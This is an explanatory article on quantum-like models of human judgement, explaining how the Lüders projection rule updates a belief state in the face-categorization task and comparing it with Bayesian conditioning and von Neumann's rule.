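# Projection-style belief updating: how quantum-like models revise a state of belief when a category is revealed

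## Deciding what to do when the category is uncertain

Quantum-like models are psychological models of judgement and choice that use the probability rules of quantum theory but not its physics. They represent an undecided person's state of belief as a vector of length one in a space whose axes are the possibilities the person might settle on. When the person learns something that excludes some of those possibilities, the modeller projects the vector onto the part of the space that fits the new information and rescales the result to length one. This step is called the Lüders rule. The standard account of the same change is Bayesian conditioning, which uses ordinary probabilities. Psychologists have tested both kinds of model on a laboratory task in which people look at a face, may or may not learn which group it belongs to, and choose how to treat it.

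### The face task

Townsend and three co-workers devised the task in 2000, and Wang and Busemeyer's *Interference effects of categorization on decision making* (2016) reports a larger version with 721 students. Participants imagine a planet with two peoples, the Adoks, who tend to be friendly, and the Lorks, who tend to be hostile. They see photographs of men's faces one at a time. Half the faces are narrow with thick lips and half are wide with thin lips. The two types are fairly easy to tell apart, but they don't fully determine the group. A narrow face is a Lork, the "bad" category, with probability .60 and an Adok, the "good" category, with probability .40, and these probabilities are reversed for a wide face.

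Faces whose features make the bad category more likely are called type b, and those whose features make the good category more likely are called type g. In the examples below, type b faces are the narrow ones. For some participants, the experimenters made the wide faces type b instead, in case narrow faces simply look more sinister.

The participant either attacks or withdraws. Attacking pays off with probability .70 if the face is bad and .30 if it is good, and withdrawing pays off whenever attacking does not. So the chance that attacking a type b face pays off is

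.60 × .70 + .40 × .30 = .54

and the chance for withdrawing is .46. Attacking is the better bet, by a little. If the participant learns that the face is bad, the figure for attacking rises to .70. If the participant learns that it is good, the figure falls to .30 and withdrawing becomes the better bet.

The instructions included none of these numbers. Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2009), in *Empirical comparison of Markov and quantum models of decision making*, described the odds only in words, and the 2016 study reused their story. Participants read that Lorks tend to be hostile but that this "is not absolute", and they learned more about the odds from feedback after each trial, such as a gift of $20 or a mugging. Their estimates of the odds may therefore have differed somewhat from the true values.

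### Three kinds of trial

The trials differ in whether the category is announced, chosen by the participant, or left undetermined before the participant chooses an action. On told trials, which the papers label X-D, the computer announces the category and the participant then chooses an action. On sorted trials (C-D), the participant names the category, chooses an action, and only then learns whether either response was right. On action-only trials (D-alone), the participant sees the face and chooses an action without naming the category or being told it.

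Some real decisions can also be made with or without first committing to a category. Wang and Busemeyer mention a doctor who must classify a biopsy as cancerous or not before choosing a treatment, and they wonder whether a police officer would be more or less likely to shoot after having to report seeing a weapon.

Participants get real information about a face's category on told trials but not on sorted trials, where they choose the category themselves. Their choice has no bearing on how the experimenters assigned the face, so after a participant calls a narrow (type b) face bad, attacking it still has a .54 chance of being rewarded. Someone trying to win as often as possible would therefore attack every type b face on sorted and action-only trials, and would withdraw only when the computer announced that the face was good. Someone who matched the odds would call 60% of these faces bad,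 then attack 70% of the "bad" ones and 30% of the "good" ones, which would mean attacking 54% of them on both kinds of trial. If people attack at different rates on sorted and action-only trials, the payoffs cannot be the reason, and the act of sorting is a likely cause.

### Conditioning by counting faces

Bayesian conditioning is easiest to see with whole faces instead of probabilities. Here are 100 type b faces, divided up as the task's odds would have it on average:

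| | Attacking pays | Withdrawing pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Good | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

Conditioning on the news that the face is bad removes the "good" row and leaves 60 faces. Attacking is rewarded for 42 of them, and 42/60 is .70. In general, a person who learns E should set the probability of every hypothesis H to p(H and E) divided by p(E), which here is .42/.60. Conditioning deletes the cases that E excludes and rescales the probabilities of the others to add up to one, which keeps the ratio among them at 42 to 18.

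A person can also use the same table to infer a face's category from the outcome of an action. For example, a participant who attacks a narrow face on an action-only trial and wins can infer that the face was bad with probability 42/54, or about .78, without being told its category.

The participant's own categorization of a face gives no new information about whether attacking will be rewarded. Suppose a participant calls 80 of the 100 narrow faces bad. Because the participant has only the narrow shape to go on, these 80 are a random draw from the hundred and should contain about 48 bad faces and 32 good ones. Attacking would be rewarded for .70 × 48 + .30 × 32 = 43.2 of the 80, which is .54, the same rate as for all 100 faces.

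### The law of total probability

Adding up a column of the table applies the law of total probability. The probability of an outcome is the average of its probabilities within each category, weighted by how likely each category is. This is how .70 and .30 gave .54.

The law applies to choices as well as payoffs, and the debate over quantum-like models is about choices. In an invented example, a participant calls 80% of narrow faces bad, then attacks 60% of the faces they call bad and 40% of those they call good. Over all sorted trials, they attack .80 × .60 + .20 × .40 = 56% of narrow faces. If they silently sort faces the same way on action-only trials, and act on the result the same way, their attack rate there should also be 56%. If they silently call some other share of faces bad but still act on the category the same way, the rate must fall between 40% and 60%, because it is a weighted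 average of the two. Psychologists call the difference between the action-only rate and the overall rate on sorted trials an interference effect. For narrow faces, Busemeyer and colleagues found an action-only attack rate higher than both the rate after "bad" and the rate after "good".

Comparing action-only trials with told trials needs more care, because the experimenters set the weights on told trials. They make 60% of narrow faces bad, while our participant would call 80% of them bad. Suppose the participant attacks 70% of faces on hearing "bad" and 40% on hearing "good". The total over told trials is .60 × .70 + .40 × .40 = 58%. A participant who silently sorts 80% of the faces as bad on action-only trials, and otherwise acts the same, attacks 64% of them. Ordinary probability alone produces this six-point gap, and Wang and Busemeyer accept that an ordinary model predicts this kind of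 interference. A gap between sorted and action-only trials is harder for an ordinary model to explain.

### Basis states, amplitudes and the Born rule

Both kinds of model describe a person's state of mind during the task using the same four basis states: good-attack, good-withdraw, bad-attack and bad-withdraw. Each basis state fully specifies the category the person settles on and the action they take.

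An ordinary probability model assigns a probability to each basis state. For a participant who has just seen a narrow face and calls such faces bad 80% of the time, the four probabilities might be .10, .10, .40 and .40, in the order just given. The two "bad" probabilities add up to .80. Attacking and withdrawing are equally likely within each category because the participant has not yet weighed the payoffs.

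A quantum-like model gives each basis state an amplitude, whose squared size gives a probability. Wang and Busemeyer start such a participant with the square roots of the four probabilities, which are about .316, .316, .632 and .632. Squaring these gives .10, .10, .40 and .40 as before. The arrow is kept at length one so that the squares add up to one. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex. An amplitude of −.632 gives the same .40 as +.632, and the squared size of .3 + .4i is .09 + .16 = .25.

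A statement such as "the face is bad" corresponds to a subspace, here the plane spanned by the bad-attack and bad-withdraw axes. Projecting the state onto that plane keeps the last two amplitudes and sets the others to zero, leaving (0, 0, .632, .632). The probability of the answer "bad" is the squared length of this projection, .40 + .40 = .80. This is the Born rule, which the physicist Max Born proposed for particles in 1926. "Attack" corresponds to the plane spanned by good-attack and bad-attack, so its probability is .10 + .40 = .50.

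According to *Quantum Cognition* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2022), the main difference between the two theories is that ordinary probability assigns numbers to subsets of a list of cases, while quantum probability assigns them to subspaces. A subset of the four basis states contains only basis states, but a plane also contains every blend of its axes. One such blend is the arrow (0, 0, .707, .707), which is wholly "bad" and exactly balanced between attacking and withdrawing.

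So far the two descriptions give the same probabilities. They differ when a person can reach the same action through either "good" or "bad" without settling on one. Suppose each route has a probability of .09, so its amplitude, the square root, is .3 or −.3. Ordinary probabilities add to .18. The quantum-like model adds the amplitudes before squaring, so the total probability is .36 if they have the same sign and zero if they have opposite signs.

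### Superposition and mixture

The two sets of numbers also correspond to different claims about the person. A mixture is an ordinary probability distribution over definite states, one of which is the person's actual state. On this view, a participant looking at a narrow face on an action-only trial already believes it is good or bad, and the .80 measures the psychologist's uncertainty about which. Asking for the category reveals an opinion the participant already held.

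A superposition is a state with non-zero amplitude on several basis states. On the quantum-like view, a participant in this state has no definite opinion until they answer or the computer announces the category. Pothos and Busemeyer call this ontic uncertainty, where the feature does not yet exist, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about a feature that exists.

Busemeyer and colleagues extend the contrast to the seconds a person spends deliberating. In the Markov model, which they use as the ordinary-probability comparison, the person moves from one definite state to the next along a single path that the theorist cannot see. In the quantum-like model, all the paths continue in parallel until the person chooses. The researchers offer this as one interpretation of the mathematics and warn: "There is no uncontroversial interpretation!"

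Wang and Busemeyer argue that superposition captures the fuzzy, uncertain feeling people have about a face when nobody has asked for its category. This is appealing, but it does not settle much, because ordinary probability can also describe a person with no definite opinion, such as one who gives "bad" a confidence of .60. Unlike that .60, the .80 in the quantum-like state is the chance that the person will answer "bad", which need not match how strongly the person believes it. Sorted trials alone cannot distinguish a superposition from a mixture, because both lead to 80 "bad" answers in a hundred. The evidence has to come from comparing sorted trials with trials on which the category stays open.

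### Where the approach came from

Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum theory, suggested that some of its principles might apply to human knowledge. In the 1990s Diederik Aerts, Robert Bordley and Andrei Khrennikov began using the theory's mathematics to model judgement, and Harald Atmanspacher followed soon after. The approach became more widely used after a 2009 special issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*, which included the face study by Busemeyer and colleagues.

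Quantum-like models were attractive partly because of older findings that were hard to reconcile with the law of total probability. Shafir and Tversky reported one in 1992, using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Of the players who knew that their opponent would defect, 97% defected, and of those who knew that the opponent would cooperate, 84% did. Among players who did not know, 63% defected, but under the law, the figure should be between 84% and 97%. The quantum-like model of the face task is adapted from one that Pothos and Busemeyer built for this game.

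The field has since spread to memory, perception and the similarity of concepts. Huang, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*, define it as using quantum theory's rules for assigning probabilities, "without the physics", to model cognition. Pothos and Busemeyer state that no current model depends on the brain being a quantum device, and the 2015 introduction *What Is Quantum Cognition, and How Is It Applied to Psychology?* sets that question aside in its opening lines. Amplitudes are a modelling choice, like the transition probabilities of a Markov model, and the case for them rests on how well they account for what people do.

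## Projecting and rescaling the belief state

The participant from the earlier example has just seen a type b face and would call it bad with probability .80. This person starts in the state (√.1, √.1, √.4, √.4), with the amplitudes in the order good-attack, good-withdraw, bad-attack, bad-withdraw. The computer then announces that the face is bad.

Projecting the state onto the "bad" plane leaves (0, 0, √.4, √.4). The squares of these amplitudes add up to .8, so the arrow is too short to be a state. The modeller therefore divides each amplitude by the arrow's length, √.8 or about .894. Because √.4 divided by √.8 is √.5, the new state is (0, 0, √.5, √.5), or about (0, 0, .707, .707).

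The Born rule now gives "bad" a probability of .5 + .5 = 1. Attacking still has a probability of .5. The model adds the payoffs in a later step.

Wang and Busemeyer use the same calculation on sorted trials, in which the participant names the category. In their model, the new state is the same whether the word "bad" comes from the computer or from the participant.

### The rule for vectors

In general, let ψ be the state before the news, E the subspace that fits the news, and P the projector onto E. The Lüders rule is

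ψ′ = Pψ / ‖Pψ‖

where ‖Pψ‖ is the length of the projected vector. The squared length is the probability that the Born rule gave E beforehand, so the modeller divides by the square root of that probability.

Projecting a second time onto the same subspace changes nothing. A participant who has said "bad" would therefore be certain to say it again if asked immediately. Physicists call this property repeatability.

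A subspace can lie at an angle to the axes. To project onto a single slanted direction, the modeller multiplies each of the state's amplitudes by the matching entry of an arrow of length one in that direction and adds the products. This sum is the overlap, and its square is the probability of the answer that the direction represents.

### What survives the update

Projection preserves the ratios between amplitudes in the subspace. Suppose the participant leaned toward attacking bad faces and started in the state (√.1, √.1, √.6, √.2). When the participant learns that the face is bad, the state becomes (0, 0, √.75, √.25), and bad-attack is still three times as likely as bad-withdraw.

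Projecting and rescaling also preserve the signs of the remaining amplitudes. The states (√.1, √.1, √.4, √.4) and (√.1, √.1, √.4, −√.4) become (0, 0, √.5, √.5) and (0, 0, √.5, −√.5). Both now give attacking a probability of .5. But the two new states are at right angles, so a question whose "yes" corresponds to the direction of the first gets a certain "yes" from a person in the first state and a certain "no" from a person in the second.

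The update erases everything about the "good" amplitudes, including their signs relative to the "bad" ones. It also erases the .80 probability of calling the face bad. In Wang and Busemeyer's model, a participant who would have called the face bad with probability .55 and one who would have done so with probability .95 end up in the same state. So does someone who has just heard that a type g face is bad, despite starting from (√.4, √.4, √.1, √.1). Yet in the first of Wang and Busemeyer's experiments, among faces they had called bad, participants attacked 58% of type b faces and 52% of type g faces. Since the updated state carries no information about the type of face, the researchers had to represent this difference elsewhere, by assuming that attacking feels more justified when a face looks bad.

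The update cannot be undone, because many different starting states lead to the same result. The rule also cannot handle a correction. If a participant in the state (0, 0, √.5, √.5) learns that the face was good after all, the projection has length zero and cannot be rescaled. Such corrections are common in the experiment, where the feedback contradicts about 40% of the "bad" answers to type b faces. The model avoids the problem by starting each new face with a new state.

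### Density matrices

A vector describes a person whose state the theorist knows exactly. Often the theorist is unsure of a person's state, or wants to describe a group whose members' states differ. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, represent both cases with a density matrix.

To write a vector as a density matrix, multiply each amplitude by every amplitude, including itself, and put the products in a square table. (With complex amplitudes, one number in each product has the sign of its imaginary part reversed.) The state (√.1, √.1, √.4, √.4) becomes:

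| | Good-attack | Good-withdraw | Bad-attack | Bad-withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-attack | .1 | .1 | .2 | .2 |
| Good-withdraw | .1 | .1 | .2 | .2 |
| Bad-attack | .2 | .2 | .4 | .4 |
| Bad-withdraw | .2 | .2 | .4 | .4 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the four probabilities. Its sum, called the trace, is one. Each of the other numbers relates two amplitudes, and would change sign if one of those amplitudes did.

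For a mixture, the theorist makes such a table for each state the person might be in, multiplies each table by the probability of that state, and adds the results. A density matrix is any table built this way. If the person is definitely in one of the four basis states, with probabilities .1, .1, .4 and .4, the density matrix has these numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The off-diagonal numbers therefore distinguish this mixture from the superposition.

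With ρ for the density matrix and Tr for the trace, the Born rule gives E the probability Tr(PρP), and the Lüders rule is

ρ′ = PρP / Tr(PρP)

Multiplying by P on the left sets the rows for excluded basis states to zero, and multiplying by P on the right does the same to the columns. For the news "bad", this leaves only the four .4s in the bottom right corner. The trace of the matrix is now .8, and dividing by it turns each .4 into .5. The result is the density matrix of (0, 0, √.5, √.5). The same steps turn the mixture into one with .5 for bad-attack, .5 for bad-withdraw and zeros off the diagonal.

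The matrix formula can give the wrong answer for told trials when people in a group start in different belief states. Suppose half of 100 people are in the state (√.1, √.1, √.4, √.4), and the other half are in the state (√.3, √.3, √.4, 0), which gives "bad" a probability of .40 and always pairs it with attacking. On sorted trials, 40 people from the first half and 20 from the second call the face bad. Of these 60 people, 20 from each half are inclined to attack, or 67% overall, and the matrix formula gives the same figure. On told trials, all 100 people hear that the face is bad, and 25 + 50 = 75 of them are inclined to attack. The formula's 67% is wrong here because all 100 people stay in the group. Projecting and rescaling each person's vector separately, then averaging the resulting probabilities, gives the correct 75%.

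### Von Neumann's earlier rule

The rule is named after the physicist Gerhart Lüders, who published it in 1951, but Sudbery's *Whose projection postulate?* (2024) traces it to Paul Dirac's 1930 textbook on quantum mechanics. Dirac was looking for the observation that disturbs a system least. The mathematician John von Neumann treated the same problem differently in 1932.

The Lüders and von Neumann rules agree when an answer corresponds to a single basis state. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues imagine an investor, Anita, whose mood has only two basis states, relaxed and not relaxed. If she says she is relaxed, only one state fits. They then give her 101 degrees of relaxation and suppose that she says "relaxed" whenever she is above the midpoint, so fifty basis states fit her answer. Under the Lüders rule, she remains spread over all fifty in the same proportions as before, whereas von Neumann's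 rule would move her to exactly one of them, even though nobody asked for her exact degree.

Von Neumann assumed that the measuring apparatus determines a set of axes within the subspace and leaves the system on one of them. Sudbery points out that von Neumann was uncomfortable that the result depends on the choice of axes. Von Neumann gave a definite formula only for starting states spread so evenly over the subspace that this choice doesn't matter. "Von Neumann's rule" here means the general version that Lüders criticized.

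Suppose three basis states have probabilities .5, .3 and .2, so that the belief state is (√.5, √.3, √.2), and the person learns that the third is ruled out. The remaining probability is .8, so the first two probabilities are rescaled to .5/.8 = .625 and .3/.8 = .375. Under the Lüders rule, the new state is (√.625, √.375, 0). Von Neumann's rule instead gives a mixture in which the person is in the first basis state with probability .625 and in the second with probability .375.

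The two rules give the same probabilities if the next question is "first or second?" They differ if the next question has a "yes" that corresponds to the equal combination of the first two axes, (√.5, √.5, 0). Under the Lüders rule, the overlap with the new state is .707 × .791 + .707 × .612 = .992, so the probability of "yes" is .992² = .984. Under von Neumann's rule, the person is on either the first or the second axis and says "yes" with probability .5 in both cases, so the total probability is .5.

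| After the news "not the third" | Lüders | Von Neumann |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of state | superposition | mixture |
| Probability of "first" | .625 | .625 |
| Probability of "second" | .375 | .375 |
| Probability of "yes" to the equal combination | .984 | .500 |

Kirkpatrick's *Translation of G. Lüders' Über die Zustandsänderung durch den Meßprozeß* gives Lüders' two reasons for rejecting von Neumann's rule. First, a measurement that reveals little should change the state only slightly. In the extreme case, a question such as "Is the face either good or bad?" has only one possible answer, so answering it should leave the state unchanged, but von Neumann's rule would still move the state onto one of the axes. Second, the new state should depend only on the old state and the question asked, not on the apparatus.

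In a commentary on the translation, Kirkpatrick argues that the two rules describe different physical interactions, so neither is simply true or false. Von Neumann's rule applies when the apparatus registers which basis state the system is in, and the Lüders rule applies when it registers only the category. A psychologist therefore has to decide whether a person who settles on "bad" also settles, at that moment, on attacking or withdrawing.

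The face model works only if hearing "bad" leaves the person in a state between attacking and withdrawing. In the 2009 version by Busemeyer and colleagues, the payoffs turn the arrow within the "bad" plane. If the strength of the payoffs is .2 on the model's scale, (0, 0, √.5, √.5) turns into a state with a .69 chance of attacking. Under von Neumann's rule, the person would already be on the bad-attack or the bad-withdraw axis, with equal probability. The same turn gives a person on the bad-attack axis a .04 chance of attacking and a person on the bad-withdraw axis a .96 chance, for an average of .50. The two axes stay at right angles as they turn, so the two chances always add up to one. With von Neumann's rule, the model would therefore predict that people who hear "bad" attack exactly half the time, whatever the payoffs.

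### The closest state that fits the news

Repeatability alone does not justify the Lüders rule. *Operations, Disturbance, and Simultaneous Measurability* points out that infinitely many ways of measuring the same quantity are repeatable. For example, if everyone who heard "bad" moved to the bad-attack axis, they would all still say "bad" the next time.

Dirac's reason for projecting was minimum disturbance, and Sudbery notes that this can be made precise. Of the arrows of length one in the subspace, the rescaled projection makes the smallest angle with the original state. In the face example the angle is about 27 degrees, compared with about 51 degrees for an arrow along the bad-attack axis. Brody (2023) applies the argument to people in *Quantum formalism for cognitive psychology*, saying that a person who learns something moves to the closest state of mind consistent with it.

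Brody measures closeness with the Bhattacharyya distance, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. The calculation multiplies the old and new probabilities of each alternative, takes the square root of each product and adds up the results. The larger the sum, the closer the distributions. If the old probabilities are .5, .3 and .2 and the third alternative is ruled out, the sum is largest when the new probabilities of the first two are .625 and .375.

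The argument assumes that the news is certain, that the person's state changes as little as possible, and that the Bhattacharyya distance is the right measure of change. Another measure can give a different answer. If one adds up the squared differences between old and new probabilities, the closest distribution that excludes the third alternative is .6 and .4, because the lost .2 is shared equally. Nothing about human thought obviously favours one measure over the other. It may seem reasonable that ruling out one alternative should leave the odds between the others unchanged, but assuming this already assumes most of the rule.

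Brody also argues that the Lüders state minimises surprise. He assigns each alternative a number and measures surprise as the squared gap between the number a person predicted and the one that occurs. Predicting from any other state gives an expected surprise at least as large, whatever numbers are assigned. However, Brody calculates the expected surprise from the probabilities in the Lüders state, so he assumes that these probabilities are right when he concludes that it is best to predict with them.

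The premise of minimum change is the hardest one to accept when the model is applied to people. Herbut (2014), in *A Review of Unitary Quantum Premeasurement Theory*, considers it an idealisation even in physics, where every direct measurement disturbs the system to some extent. Brody points out that an unlikely result in a physical measurement is a rare event, but when a person learns that something they thought very unlikely is true, their earlier state of mind was misguided. It's not clear why they should then stay as close to that state as they can.

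For example, a participant in the state (√.475, √.475, √.04, √.01) thinks the face is almost certainly good. If the computer announces that it is bad, the Lüders rule gives attacking a probability of .04/(.04 + .01) = .80. The participant's new attitude depends entirely on the ratio between two tiny probabilities, which they may never have had reason to think about. Many people would probably form a new judgment instead of rescaling the old one.

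### Conditional probability for subspaces

A second argument treats the Lüders rule as conditional probability extended to statements that correspond to subspaces. In *Von Neumann's Projection Postulate as a Probability Conditionalization Rule in Quantum Mechanics* (1977), Bub rewrote ordinary probability in terms of matrices and showed that the ordinary conditioning rule then takes the form of Lüders's correction to von Neumann.

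Later work strengthened the link. When a person learns E, the probability of any statement F that implies E should rise from p(F) to p(F)/p(E). In ordinary probability, this ratio rule determines the new probability of every statement, because any statement divides into a part inside E, which the rule covers, and a part outside E, whose probability drops to zero. Subspaces do not always divide this way. In the three-state example, the direction (√.5, 0, √.5) lies neither inside the plane "not the third" nor at right angles to it, so the ratio rule does not directly give its probability after the person learns "not the third".

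According to *Physical Reality and Information* (2010) and *Bayesianism, Conditional Probability and Laplace Law of Succession in Quantum Mechanics* (2021), exactly one assignment of probabilities to all subspaces obeys the ratio rule inside E, and it is the one the Lüders rule gives. The proof relies on Gleason's theorem, which says that if the probabilities of subspaces at right angles to each other always add up properly, all the probabilities come from a single density matrix. The new probabilities must therefore come from some density matrix σ. Since E is now certain, σ has no part outside E. Inside E, the ratio rule fixes the probability that σ gives to every direction, and these probabilities determine σ completely. The result is σ = PρP/p(E). In the example, this gives the slanted direction (√.5, 0, √.5) a probability of .31.

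Von Neumann's rule breaks the ratio rule. Before the news, the equal combination (√.5, √.5, 0) had a probability of .787. It lies inside the plane "not the third", which had a probability of .8, so its new probability under the ratio rule should be .787/.8 = .984, but von Neumann's rule gives .5.

Gleason's theorem requires at least three dimensions, so this argument applies to the four-dimensional face model but not to a model whose only axes are "good" and "bad".

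The Lüders rule can also be derived from betting. *Bayesianism, Conditional Probability and Laplace Law of Succession* requires that no bookmaker can combine a person's bets so that the person loses whatever happens. Applying this requirement only to sets of bets on compatible questions is enough to yield both the Born rule and the Lüders rule. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (2025) works out a fair price for a bet that counts only if E happens. The same formula gives Bayes' rule for ordinary events and the Lüders rule for subspaces.

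These proofs require a person to have a probability for every subspace, including many that don't correspond to any question psychologists have asked. They also require the probability of an answer to stay the same whatever the alternatives are. People often violate this second requirement, since the wording and grouping of options can change their judgements. Quantum-like modellers have an extra reason to be cautious about it, because these framing effects are among the findings they hope to explain.

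Chiribella, Cabello and colleagues (2019), in *General Bayesian Theories and the Emergence of the Exclusivity Principle*, add the easier-to-accept premise that learning E should change nothing for a person already certain of E. The Lüders rule satisfies this premise. Von Neumann's rule does not, because hearing "not the third" a second time would turn the superposition (√.625, √.375, 0) into a mixture.

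The .80 in the face model is the chance that the participant will say "bad", so the conditional probability argument applies most directly to a psychologist who hears that answer and wants to predict what the same participant will say next. On told trials, the psychologist learns nothing from the experimenters' announcement about what the participant would have said. To use the Lüders rule on these trials, the modeller must also assume that hearing "bad" puts a person in the same state as saying it. Wang and Busemeyer make this assumption, which does not follow from the theorem.

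### Preferences that stay consistent

The third argument comes from decision theory. Danilov, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Vergopoulos (2018), in *Dynamic consistency of expected utility under non-classical (quantum) uncertainty*, consider a person who chooses between bets on the answers to possibly incompatible questions. They first assume that the person's preferences are orderly, for example that the person can rank any two bets, never ranks bets in a circle, and does not care how a bet is described if it pays the same prizes on the same events. They prove that such a person chooses as if their beliefs were a density matrix and they valued each bet by its expected utility.

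Two further conditions govern what happens when the person learns E:

- Two bets that pay the same within E are now equally good, whatever they would have paid outside it.
- If two bets pay the same outside E, and both are compatible with the question that E answers, the person ranks them the same way after the news as before.

The second condition is called dynamic consistency. Danilov and colleagues prove that a person who can still rank all bets after the news satisfies both conditions if and only if they update their beliefs by the Lüders rule.

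Suppose one bet pays $10 for the first alternative and another pays $16 for the second, the probabilities are .5, .3 and .2 as before, and the person cares only about the expected amount. The first bet is worth $5.00 and the second $4.80, so the person prefers the first. After the news "not the third", the bets are worth $6.25 and $6.00 under the Lüders rule, so the person still prefers the first. A person who moved to .6 and .4 instead would value them at $6.00 and $6.40 and would prefer the second, even though neither bet paid anything on the alternative that was ruled out.

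Von Neumann's rule can cause the same kind of reversal. One bet pays $1 for a "yes" to the equal combination, and another pays 60 cents if the answer is not the third. Before the news, they are worth about 79 cents and 48 cents. Afterwards, under von Neumann's rule, they are worth 50 cents and 60 cents.

Dynamic consistency protects the person only when the bets are compatible with the question. Danilov and colleagues give the example of a customer deciding whether to buy a smartphone for $300. The customer thinks the phone has a .25 probability of being excellent, and worth $600 to them, and a .75 probability of being standard, and worth $100. Its expected value is $225, so they don't buy it. The seller then brings up whether the phone is glamorous, and the customer asks if Beyoncé uses it. Glamour and quality are incompatible perspectives, with axes 45 degrees apart, so whether the seller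 truthfully answers yes or no, the projection leaves the customer assigning equal probability to "excellent" and "standard". The phone is now worth $350 to them (the paper gives 400 by mistake), and they buy it after initially rejecting it.

The theory therefore describes a person who cannot hold two perspectives together, which a seller can exploit, but who can rank every conceivable bet and keep those rankings consistent whenever the questions are compatible. The condition that descriptions don't matter is again doubtful for real people, and Danilov and colleagues mention that other decision theorists have dropped it to allow for framing effects. Dynamic consistency is an attractive account of how someone ought to respond to news, but the claim that people actually respond this way needs separate evidence.

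The argument also fits told trials much better than sorted ones. On told trials, the participant learns something that affects the payoffs, but on sorted trials, the participant's own answer provides no such information. Someone who called a type b face good and then treated that answer as new information would put the chance that attacking is rewarded at .30 and withdraw, lowering their chance of a reward from .54 to .46. A person with consistent preferences would leave their beliefs about the face unchanged. To project the state after a participant's own answer, a modeller needs a psychological reason, such as the idea that answering creates an opinion that was not there before.

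## Comparison with Bayesian conditioning

The Lüders rule and Bayesian conditioning agree whenever the revealed information and the next question are compatible, meaning that applying their projectors in either order gives the same result. Category and action are compatible. Projecting a state onto "bad" and "attack", in either order, leaves only the bad-attack amplitude.

In the earlier example, the news "bad" changed the superposition from (√.1, √.1, √.4, √.4) to (0, 0, √.5, √.5). Bayesian conditioning changes the matching mixture from (.1, .1, .4, .4) to (0, 0, .5, .5), so both updates give the same probabilities.

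### Proof for compatible questions

Let P be the projector for the news E, and Q the projector for a hypothesis H.

1. After the news, the Lüders rule gives the state Pψ / ‖Pψ‖.
2. The Born rule then gives H the probability ‖QPψ‖² / ‖Pψ‖².
3. If the questions are compatible, QP and PQ are the same operation. It keeps the part of the state that lies in both subspaces, so it is the projector for the statement "H and E".
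4. The top of the fraction is therefore p(H and E), the bottom is p(E), and the ratio is the one Bayesian conditioning gives.

For "attack" after "bad", this is .4/.8 = .5. Guerra Bobo (2013) gives the same proof for density matrices in *On Quantum Conditional Probability*. The proof holds for any starting state, whether a superposition or a mixture.

Bayesian conditioning is a special case of projection, as Bub showed with matrices. Liu (2023), in *A Quantum Bayes' Rule and Related Inference*, reaches the same result by writing an ordinary probability distribution on the diagonal of a density matrix.

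In the face task, therefore, the projection step alone cannot distinguish a quantum-like model from an ordinary Bayesian one. The two can differ only if the task includes a question whose subspace lies at an angle to the "good" and "bad" planes.

### Incompatible questions

Ordinary probability defines every statement over a single list of cases. Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos (2018), in *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*, call this a hidden assumption. In psychological terms, it means that people use the same set of features to think about two different questions. If they use different sets, a modeller can represent the questions with subspaces at an angle to each other.

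Suppose a person is in the state (1, 0) and H corresponds to the first axis, so the person is certain of H. The news E corresponds to the direction (.8, .6). The probability of E is .8² = .64, and after hearing E the person is in the state (.8, .6). The probability of H is now .64.

Guerra Bobo uses an example of this kind, about the spin of a particle, to show how far the result is from ordinary conditional probability. The Lüders rule gives H a probability strictly between 0 and 1 after E is revealed. Ordinary reasoning might suggest 1, because someone already certain of H should stay certain after learning anything that had some chance of being true. It might also suggest 0, because the two lines meet only at the origin, so H and E have no case in common.

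The formula is still ‖QPψ‖² / ‖Pψ‖², but the numerator is now the probability that the person says yes to E and then yes to H, which is .64 × .64 = .41. If H comes first, the probability of two yeses is 1 × .64 = .64. The probability of a joint event should not depend on the order of the questions, so neither number can be the probability of "H and E".

The law of total probability also fails, as *A general quantum information model for the contextual dependent systems* (2011) points out for incompatible questions. In this example, the person says yes to E and then yes to H with probability .41, and no to E and then yes to H with probability .36 × .36 = .13. These add up to .54, but the person would certainly say yes to H if asked about it first. The difference between .54 and 1 is an interference effect.

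Another option is to use the intersection of the two subspaces, as ordinary probability uses the intersection of two sets. Guerra Bobo shows that the resulting numbers do not add up as probabilities should. In the example, the direction (.8, .6) meets each axis only at the origin, so H and its opposite would both have probability zero after the news, although one of them must be the answer.

### Whether it is a conditional probability

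*Quantum probabilities* (2010) presents the Lüders rule as generalising Bayesian updating to a wider class of events. *Sufficiency of the counterfactual account of Lüders' rule* (2025) warns that the notation only looks like that of conditional probability, because incompatible quantities need not have a joint probability.

Guerra Bobo accepts that the Lüders rule is the only one that extends the ratio rule to all subspaces, but denies that this makes it conditional probability. In her example, learning that a die roll was odd raises the probability of a 1 from 1/6 to 1/3, and the calculation depends on what the roll of 1 and the odd rolls have in common. She finds no equivalent for incompatible statements, and concludes that the Lüders number can only be read as a tool for predicting the result of one measurement made after another. Earman (2019), in *Lüders conditionalization*, largely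 agrees and sharpens the critique.

A psychologist who only wants to predict the next answer can accept this reading. It matters more to someone who claims that people who project are reasoning well, because the usual defences of Bayesian conditioning do not automatically apply to projection. Meehan and Steeger (2023), in *An accuracy-based approach to quantum conditionalization*, offer a different kind of defence, arguing that the Lüders rule does well when beliefs are scored by accuracy. A rival rule they call retrodiction does worse on many of these measures.

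Another objection is that the probabilities can be symmetric. If E and H are both single directions, the probability of H after E equals the probability of E after H, since both are the square of the overlap between E and H. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* (2020) counts this against the conditional reading, because ordinary conditional probabilities are not symmetric. *Inconclusive quantum measurements and decisions under uncertainty* (2016) also rejects that reading, and cites experiments by Boyer-Kassem and colleagues as contradicting it.

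People do sometimes reason symmetrically. Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos describe the inverse fallacy, in which people treat the chance of a disease given a positive test as equal to the chance of a positive test given the disease. But they add that nobody thinks a dead person must have been murdered just because a murdered person must be dead.

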